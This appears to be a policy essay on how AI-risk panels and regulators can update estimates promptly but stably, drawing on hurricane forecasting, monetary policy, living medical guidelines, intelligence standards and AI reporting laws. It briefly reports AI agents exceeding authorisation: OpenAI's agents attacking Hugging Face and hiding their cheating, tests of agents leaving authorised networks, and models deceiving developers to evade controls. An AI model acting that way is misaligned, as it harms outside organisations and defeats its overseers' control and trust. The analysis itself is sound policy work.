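Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center issue a new forecast of a storm's path every six hours, and they avoid changing the last one by much. A big change that they later have to reverse can damage their credibility, according to *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction*, a training presentation from the centre (Zelinsky and Pasch, 2023). Zelinsky and Pasch call a track that swings from side to side "windshield wipering", and think it "better to lag events a little bit".

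The forecasting of Hurricane Dennis, which struck the United States in July 2005, is an example of when it is better for an assessment to change slowly. At noon GMT on 6 July, the official forecast track led to the western end of the Florida panhandle, close to the average of the computer models. Six hours later, most of the models had shifted sharply west, towards New Orleans, but the forecasters moved their track only as far as Alabama. Twelve hours after that, the models swung back east, which left the official track in the middle of them and very close to the path that Dennis took. If the forecasters had followed the models, they would have alarmed New Orleans for half a day and reassured the people who were in danger.

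One well-chosen storm proves little, since the models could have been right about New Orleans. But *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* reports that the centre's official forecasts are generally at least as accurate as those of the best models, and also consistent. The small steps don't seem to reduce accuracy much, probably in part because the centre takes another step six hours later. A body that publishes once a year and moves a third of the way each time would need years to make the same correction.

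In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) tested whether people lose trust in a forecaster who changes the forecast. In three experiments, nearly 700 students saw a snow forecast two days ahead and again one day ahead, advised a school whether to close, and then learned how much snow had fallen. They rated their trust in the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 6. Changing the forecast reduced trust, but being wrong reduced it more. The most useful comparison is between a forecaster who changes the forecast and is right and one who keeps it and is wrong.

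| Experiment | Trust if the forecast changed and was right | Trust if it stayed the same and was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

The difference in the third experiment was small enough to be due to chance. Still, the forecaster did not gain by sticking to a wrong forecast in any of the three experiments.

These snow forecasts were artificial, with changes of about two inches. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) reports a later experiment with 398 students that used realistic forecasts drawn from historical records. Larger changes between the two forecasts slightly increased trust, the opposite of what Burgeno and Joslyn had predicted. They suggest that a changing forecast alerted people to the uncertainty and led them to choose more carefully.

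Students who advised on snow in the experiments learned the next day how much had fallen, but readers of an AI risk report may never learn whether a 10% estimate was right. Even an accurate panel therefore can't count on regaining the trust it loses by changing its estimate. The most comparable result is the trust that students reported before they knew how much snow had fallen. A changed forecast lowered that rating by 0.1 to 0.3 points in the first three experiments and raised it slightly in the fourth, so the fear of looking inconsistent seems exaggerated, at least for forecasts. Burgeno and Joslyn note that people may be less tolerant of changing advice ("evacuate", "stay") than of changing predictions, though nobody has properly tested this. If they're right, that is another reason to keep instructions fairly stable while updating estimates freely.

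### Smaller steps when effects are uncertain

Economists have a more formal argument for caution. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who doesn't know exactly how strongly a policy will work. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points. It expects each one-point rise in interest rates to lower inflation by 1 point, but the true effect varies around that average with a standard deviation of s. If the bank raises rates by A points, its expected squared miss is

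(2 − A)² + s²A²

The first part is how far the bank will miss on average, and the second is the uncertainty that the policy itself adds. The total is smallest when

A = 2 / (1 + s²)

If s is 0.5, the best increase is 1.6 points instead of 2. The bank will fall a little short of its target on average, but the expected squared miss drops from 1 to 0.8. If s is 1, the bank should raise rates by only 1 point. Alan Blinder, an economist who helped run the US central bank, described the advice as to work out the right policy "and then do less". According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), he thought this extremely wise but admitted that it doesn't hold in every model.

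*Uncertainty, Learning, and Gradual Monetary Policy* (Sack, 1998) adds that a central bank learns how interest rates affect the economy by watching the effects of its recent choices. It knows least about rates far from the current one, so it should change rates gradually and learn from each change. A government introducing the first licences for AI models is in a similar position, because nobody has seen the effects of such licences.

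Brainard's argument is easy to misuse, though. It covers uncertainty about what a policy will do, not uncertainty about the state of the economy, as Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2024) point out in *A pitfall of cautiousness*. A government can therefore cite Brainard for starting small when it is unsure whether a safeguard works, but not when it is unsure whether the danger exists. Noisy data are a separate reason for caution, as the San Francisco Fed (2005) explains, but an institution that has already used a lower gain to account for noise shouldn't shrink its response again for the same noise.

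The formula also treats doing too much and doing too little as equally bad. Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, compared Brainard's advice to starting with a smaller dose of an unfamiliar medicine. But *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (Powell, 2018) gives two cases where doing too little is the worse mistake. One is when a policymaker is trying to prevent a disaster such as a financial crisis. The other is when people are starting to doubt that the central bank will control inflation, because a weak response would confirm their doubts.

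Dupraz and colleagues explain how a cautious policy can be self-defeating. If companies know that the central bank will respond weakly to inflation, they expect higher prices and raise their own, adding to inflation. In the simplest version of their model, the bank ends up raising rates as much as it would have without caution, and inflation is further from its target. Similarly, if AI developers expected every regulator to respond to danger in small steps, they might see less reason to prepare safeguards early, and the regulator would later face a larger problem.

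An institution can also be justified in favoring one option when a mistake in the other direction would be harder to correct. Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015) argue in *Risk Management for Monetary Policy Near the Zero Lower Bound* that when interest rates are near zero, uncertainty should make a central bank keep them lower than it otherwise would. The bank can raise rates if inflation appears, but it can't cut them much further if the economy weakens. Similarly, an AI company can release a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) next year if the model turns out to be safe, but it can't recall them once people have copied them.

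Waiting has sometimes worked very well. In 1996 many officials at the US Federal Reserve wanted to raise interest rates because unemployment seemed too low to last without inflation. Their chairman, Alan Greenspan, suspected that the economy had changed. Jerome Powell, a later chairman, sums up the strategy as "Let's wait one more meeting". For over two years the Fed raised rates only once, while inflation fell. A mistake would have been easy to correct, because the next meeting was never more than about two months away and people trusted the Fed to control inflation. A regulator that waits for one more annual report has to wait longer and lacks that trust, so its mistakes would be harder to correct.

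### What three months of waiting costs

Suppose an institution must decide whether to adopt a safeguard now or wait three months for a study that will settle whether a danger is real. The institution thinks there is a 10% chance that it is. The safeguard costs 1 unit a month, and going without it causes losses of 30 units a month if the danger is real.

waiting: 10% × 30 × 3 = 9

acting now: 1 × 3 = 3

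Acting now costs a third as much as waiting, even though the danger is probably not real. The institution still gets the study's results after three months, and it can remove the safeguard if the news is good. The prospect of better evidence, which people often cite in defense of waiting, is a reason to wait only if acting now would prevent the study or be hard to reverse.

The safeguard is worth having whenever the probability of danger is above about 3.3%. The length of the wait doesn't affect this threshold, because waiting a year would multiply both totals by four. Other numbers can reverse the result.

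| What changes | Waiting three months | Acting now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3 |
| The probability of danger is 2% | 1.8 | 3 |
| The harm is 5 a month | 1.5 | 3 |
| The safeguard costs 4 a month | 9 | 12 |
| The safeguard prevents only a quarter of the harm | 9 | 9.75 |

In the last row, the institution pays 3 for the safeguard and still suffers three-quarters of the expected harm. Advocates of a precaution often leave out this possibility.

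How easily the institution can undo the precaution matters even more. Suppose removing the safeguard causes a loss of R, perhaps because companies have rebuilt their systems around it. There's a 90% chance that the study will show no danger and the institution will want to remove the safeguard, so the expected loss from acting now is 3 + 0.9R. Once R is above about 6.7, waiting has the lower expected loss. R could easily be that high for a law that takes years to repeal. It is almost zero for a filter that a company can switch off in an afternoon, so adopting the filter should require much weaker evidence.

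Weather decisions have the same structure. In Burgeno and Joslyn's later experiment, students lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for keeping it open in heavy snow. They should therefore have closed the school whenever the chance of heavy snow was above 33%. Of their wrong choices, 65% were to keep the school open when they should have closed it.

An institution can learn to make that mistake from experience. The harm of 30 a month might be an average that comes from a 1% chance each month of losing 3,000. Given the 90% chance that there is no danger, a three-month wait would then have only about a 0.3% chance of ending in disaster. An institution that waited like this a hundred times would probably see nothing go wrong, and could conclude that waiting had been wise.

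The calculation's weakness is that nobody knows the true numbers for AI. People can always choose estimates of the harm and of the safeguard's burden that support the decision they already prefer. But a decision to wait depends on the same unknown numbers, and writing down the estimates at least shows which ones people disagree about.

### Current beliefs and steady conduct

An institution can revise its estimate as often as the evidence requires without switching safeguards on and off each time, if it uses two thresholds. For example, it could require a safeguard when the probability of danger rises above 5% and lift the safeguard only when the probability falls below 3%.

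| Month | Published estimate | Safeguard with one threshold, at 4% | Safeguard with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | Off | Off |
| 2 | 5.2% | On | On |
| 3 | 3.8% | Off | On |
| 4 | 4.6% | On | On |
| 5 | 3.6% | Off | On |
| 6 | 4.4% | On | On |
| 7 | 2.8% | Off | Off |

Companies have to change what they do six times in seven months with one threshold but only twice with two, and readers get the same estimates either way.

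The gap between the thresholds causes only small losses if they lie on either side of the break-even point, which is 3.3% in the earlier example. When the estimated risk is just above 3%, the institution may be paying 1 a month for a safeguard that prevents 0.9 of expected harm, a loss of 0.1. When it is just below 5%, the institution may be saving 1 a month by not having the safeguard but accepting 1.5 of expected harm, a loss of 0.5. The second loss is five times as large, which is a reason to move the upper threshold closer to 4%.

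When Moody's suspects that it will have to lower a company's credit rating but isn't sure, it leaves the rating alone and publishes a warning, either a negative "outlook" or, if the matter is more pressing, a place on its "watchlist". Cantor and Mann report that companies on review for a downgrade defaulted about as often as companies rated two notches lower, and companies with a negative outlook defaulted about as often as those one notch lower. Investors who read the warnings therefore get more accurate information than from the ratings alone, while funds whose rules mention only the rating don't have to sell.

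This works only if the rules refer to the slow signal. If a law required a safeguard whenever a panel's latest estimate was above 4%, the panel's members would know that a small revision could cost companies a lot of money, and they would be tempted to leave the estimate unchanged.

Critics can object that a gap between the thresholds for imposing and removing a safeguard entrenches mistakes. Suppose an institution puts the chance of a danger at 4% and has no safeguard. An alarming study raises the estimate to 6%, and the institution imposes one. Then other researchers find an error in the study, and the estimate goes back to 4%. The safeguard stays, even though the institution didn't think it was necessary when the estimate was 4% before.

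With the costs in the example, this mistake is harmless, because the safeguard is worth having even at 4%. It would be expensive if the institution had misjudged the costs. If the safeguard really costs 3 a month, it breaks even at 10%, and keeping it at 4% wastes 1.8 a month for as long as the estimate stays there. The companies that pay for the safeguard will complain, but an official who lifts it risks being blamed for anything that happens afterwards.

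A safeguard can also prevent the institution from learning that the safeguard was unnecessary. If a company filters out every dangerous request and no attack happens, the filter may be working or there may never have been a danger. The estimate could then stay above 3% for years because nobody has any new evidence. The company could get some evidence by testing the model in a laboratory with its safeguards off, as OpenAI did when it measured whether GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets.

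The institution can make an exception to its rule for the faulty study. The gap is meant to stop safeguards from coming and going with ordinary noise. When the evidence that triggered a safeguard turns out to be wrong, the institution should lift the safeguard if it would not impose it today under the 5% threshold.

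## Which procedures help institutions update sooner without becoming erratic?

Two thresholds can keep safeguards steady while an institution's estimate changes, but someone still has to revise the estimate. The best evidence on how often to do this comes from medicine. Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which combine all the trials of a treatment, and researchers have measured how long those reviews stay accurate.

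### Living reviews

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. It counted a review as out of date when new trials changed whether a main result was statistically significant, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or revealed something else that mattered to doctors, such as a new harm. The median review stayed current for 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years, 15% within one, and 7% when published.

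Reviews go out of date at such different rates that no single revision interval suits them all. A body that revised every review after five years would leave nearly a quarter of them out of date for at least three years. If it revised each one after a year, it would find nothing important to change in about 85%.

Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, first aimed to update them whenever new evidence appeared and later switched to every two years. It had more than 6,000 reviews and couldn't keep them all current, according to *When and how to update systematic reviews*. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found that only 43% of 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010 had been updated by June 2017. Of the 204 updates that pooled results for a main outcome, 8 changed a conclusion. The other updates told readers that the old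 conclusion still held, but they took a lot of work for that result.

Living guidelines are meant to avoid this waste. The team searches for new studies at short intervals and revises a recommendation only when the evidence meets criteria agreed beforehand. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* reports that teams searched daily for COVID-19 studies at the height of the pandemic and every three months for stroke studies. The team can revise one recommendation without waiting to revise the rest of the document.

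The best data come from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*. NICE searched for new evidence every week, yet the median recommendation lasted 739 days, or 335 days for those about drugs. After an update was triggered, NICE took 29 days on average to publish it. So an institution can check its judgements every week without changing them every week. Such constant change is the main fear people have about frequent updating.

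But most of the recommendations behind the 739-day figure rested on the committee's consensus, and these lasted more than twice as long as those based on quantitative studies. Some may have survived because nobody ran a study that could contradict them. Nobody has run such a study for many judgements about severe AI risk either, so lasting a long time wouldn't show that they were right. The 29-day figure also includes withdrawals, which presumably take less work than a new review of the evidence.

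Living guidelines, which are updated continually, fail mostly for lack of money. *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?* found that Australia's living stroke guidelines went well and that users thought continual updating increased trust, but that it takes a lot of resources. A group that wrote a guideline on high blood pressure in pregnancy expected parts of it to need updating within two years, but couldn't keep it living without sustained funding (*Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension in Pregnancy Guideline 2023*). An AI panel should therefore continually update only a few judgements. Whether agents can carry out a cyberattack alone is a good candidate, because it is important, uncertain and likely to attract new evidence.

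### Short updates between full assessments

The Key Updates to the *International AI Safety Report* shortened the wait between editions by covering only some subjects. Since 2023, a team of climate scientists has instead recalculated a fixed set of the IPCC's most important numbers every year. The fourth edition, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), came out in June 2026 with data to the end of 2025. It estimated human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C a decade.

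More than 70 scientists worked on it, according to EU Reporter. They can finish in about five months partly because they don't reopen arguments about method. They follow the methods of the IPCC's last assessment, change them only where new data or improvements require it, and leave fundamentally different approaches to the next assessment. Readers can then be fairly sure that a change in a figure reflects the climate or better measurements rather than the opinions of a new group of authors.

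Because of the same restriction, any mistake in the method carries over into the annual figures. If a similar team had updated the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range every year by the 2007 method, its figures would have looked up to date but would have left out the acceleration of ice flow each time. Forster and colleagues also warn that funding decisions threaten some of the ocean and satellite measurements they need.

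An AI panel could publish a quarterly table of time horizons, test results and incident counts, and interpret them only in its annual report. It would have to replace its measures more often than climate scientists do, because AI benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two.

### Explaining changed and unchanged judgements

American intelligence agencies have a rule about revisions that AI panels could copy almost word for word. It grew out of the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq, which used confidence language without explaining it. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on how agencies express uncertainty, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 put this into practice in 2007.

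The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to state whether each major judgement is consistent with earlier published analysis, changes it, or covers a topic for the first time. They must also explain how "new information or different reasoning" led to the judgement. The explanation can be short but should avoid boilerplate.

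This addresses the delay that comes from starting with the previous text, because people now need a reason to keep a sentence as well as to change it. Distinguishing new information from different reasoning also helps. The UN panel's September brief used a broader definition of loss of control than the *International AI Safety Report* had in February, and with a note on changes, readers would have known how much of the apparent shift came from the definition.

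The rule exempts recurrent products such as daily crisis reports, which need to mention only changes. An old judgement can therefore go unexamined for months in the documents agencies publish most often. Highlighting changes can also mislead, as it did in 2007, when the public focused on Iran's halted weapons programme and overlooked its continuing enrichment. Agencies must regularly grade their products against the directive, but the grades measure compliance, not whether agencies update their estimates sooner.

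### Numbers, dissents and private estimates

ODNI also ties words to probabilities. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. An estimate could rise from 6% to 19% without changing the published word, even though that rise takes evidence nearly four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A rise from 19% to 21% would change the word to "unlikely."

A panel that publishes a numerical probability can make small revisions as evidence arrives, instead of waiting until the evidence justifies a different adjective. It can also check its accuracy later, as the Canadian intelligence unit did with its 1,514 forecasts. But newspapers may report "20%" as if somebody had measured it. A panel can reduce that problem by publishing the spread of its members' views, although newspapers will probably still put one figure in the headline.

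Published dissents save time because members don't have to argue until everyone accepts the same wording. The directive requires analysts to bring significant differences between agencies to readers' attention. But readers of the Soviet missile estimates couldn't easily tell which dissenting footnote to believe. A dissent is more helpful if its author says which evidence the others have misjudged.

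Structured expert elicitation goes further by removing the need for an agreed judgement. Each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high estimate of a precisely defined quantity. The experts then compare their evidence and reasons, and revise their figures in private. An organiser combines the final figures by a formula and publishes the result with the spread. In some versions, the organiser first asks questions with known answers and gives more weight to the experts who do well on them.

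Because the published figure is an average of the experts' estimates, nobody has to give way and the organiser can publish on a fixed date. One unpersuaded member can't hold the figure in place, as they could under a unanimity rule. But the average will still move too little if the experts don't compare evidence. The experts must also document their reasoning, or the next institution may reject the whole exercise, as the IPCC did in 2013 with an estimate of sea-level rise.

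Elicitation also can't make experts agree. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk still differed about eightfold after structured debate. An average of the two groups' estimates would match almost nobody's view, and the organiser could raise or lower it by inviting more of one group.

### Triggers and expiry dates

A trigger is an event, named in advance, that obliges an institution to reopen a judgement. It mainly shortens the time between noticing something and deciding that it matters. McFarlane and colleagues list NICE's triggers, which include a directly relevant new study, a change in the law, the withdrawal of a drug, and data showing a marked change in how many patients die. For AI, one trigger might be an agent's first unauthorised attack outside a test.

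Triggers make an institution erratic if they dictate the new estimate as well as the review. Suppose a panel watches 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of crossing its line in a given quarter through noise alone. The chance that at least one will do so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The panel would sound a false alarm in most quarters if it raised the published risk at every crossing. If a crossing only triggers a review, it takes a few days' work. Waiting for two crossings at once would cut the chance of a false alarm to 26%, but the panel might then miss a real danger that shows up in only one indicator.

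Any list of triggers will miss some events. A company that writes its own triggers can also reword them as it gets close to meeting them, and Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice in five months. Its reasons were decent, but outsiders could have trusted them more easily if someone else had controlled the wording.

An expiry date covers the case in which nothing on the list happens. The institution publishes a judgement with a date after which it no longer stands behind it. The date should depend on how fast the subject moves. Suppose a judgement about cyberattacks would need rethinking once AI can complete tasks four times as long. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, those two doublings take 7.2 months. If publication takes two months, the judgement should expire about five months after it appears.

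Medicine has relied on softer deadlines, and the Cochrane figures show that updates fall behind when nobody funds the work. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* reports that a team trying to update a review of animal studies of nerve pain after three years found 11,000 new publications to screen.

Staff under such pressure may renew old judgements without rereading the evidence. If they let a warning lapse instead, readers may think the risk has passed. An expired judgement should therefore stay on the website, labelled as not re-examined, and any safeguards that depend on it should stay in place until somebody re-examines it.

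### Outside review

Outside review mostly remedies directional bias, and it can add delay. If reviewers must finish before an institution publishes, the evidence gets older while they work. Reviewers can also publish afterwards. METR's review of the automated research section in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report appeared 83 days after the report, and Anthropic declared its threshold met five days later. The review may have helped prompt that declaration, but Anthropic had already signalled that it might make one soon.

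California is building a profession of outside AI reviewers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI. AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers. A software trade association objected that California would be locking in its own rules while national and international standards were still developing.

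These audits examine whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its procedure exactly without asking whether its 10% estimate should have been 30%. To speed up a judgement, a reviewer needs access to the evidence behind it and permission to publish a different figure.

### What the law requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists the duties in SB 53, California's September 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. New York's version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Most of the duties in both apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

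| Duty | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the safety framework | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Disclose a changed framework | Publicly within 30 days of a material change, with a justification | The same | To the EU's AI Office within 5 business days |
| Report on a model's risks | With each new or substantially modified model | The same | On release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
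| Summarise risks from internal use | To the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | No separate interval |
| Report a serious incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Report imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | No separate deadline |

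Under the EU code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must also update a model's report when they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds, so new evidence can trigger a revision even when the model hasn't changed. The American laws have no equivalent requirement for unchanged models.

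New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company can't extend it by putting off its conclusion. Large developers must also renew a disclosure statement every two years, but it covers ownership and contact details, not risk.

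In 2026, California came under pressure to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law before its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 November, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

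The attack showed how narrow the reporting duty is. Under both state laws, a "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, but lawyers could dispute whether the incident meets the rest of that definition. The attack seems to fit the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches better.

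Reports can also reach the public long after they reach the state. The summaries of risks from internal use are confidential. An earlier draft of SB 53 required these assessments to be published, but lawmakers removed that requirement (California State Assembly). California must publish anonymised incident totals every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. If a company reports an incident in February 2027, an outside panel that relies on these totals might not learn of it for eleven months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, treats the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen evaluation and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

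California also requires its technology department to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. But neither state requires a company to explain why it hasn't changed its framework, or to publish its old and new estimates of a risk side by side.

### A worked change record

An institution could put most of these procedures on a single page. The record below comes from an invented panel with 12 members.

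| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judgement | By the end of 2028, an AI agent will break into an outside organisation's computers without anyone telling it to, and cause at least $10 million in damage |
| Old probability | 20%, published 1 February 2027 |
| New evidence, up to 20 April 2027 | A: in an independent test, agents from two of four companies left their authorised network. B: all four companies have since isolated their test networks |
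| Weight of the evidence | A is 3 times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. B is two-thirds as likely |
| New probability | 33%, published 10 May 2027 |
| Reason for the change | New information. The definition and method are the same |
| Dissent | Two members say 17%. They think almost any agent would have left such a badly guarded network, and give A a weight of 1.2 |
| What would move it next | A repeat of the test on a well-secured network, due in September. If agents leave again, 60%. If none do, 20% |
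| Expires | 25 November 2027, or when a trigger reopens it |

The old probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so the new odds are

1/4 × 3 × 2/3 = 1/2

or a probability of 33%. With the dissenters' weight for A, the odds are 1/4 × 1.2 × 2/3, or 1 to 5, which is 17%. They think the risk has fallen slightly while the other ten think it has risen by more than half, and a reader can see that the whole disagreement is about one test. If one of the companies published its own account of that test, the panel would have little reason to move again.

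Readers can check the forecast for September as well. The panel thinks agents have a 60% chance of leaving the secured network if the event is going to happen and a 20% chance if it isn't, which makes the overall chance one in three. The average of the two possible new estimates is then

1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 20% = 33%

which matches the figure published in May. If the panel had given the same one-in-three chance but promised to move to 60% or 30%, the average would have been 40%, and it should have published 40% in May.
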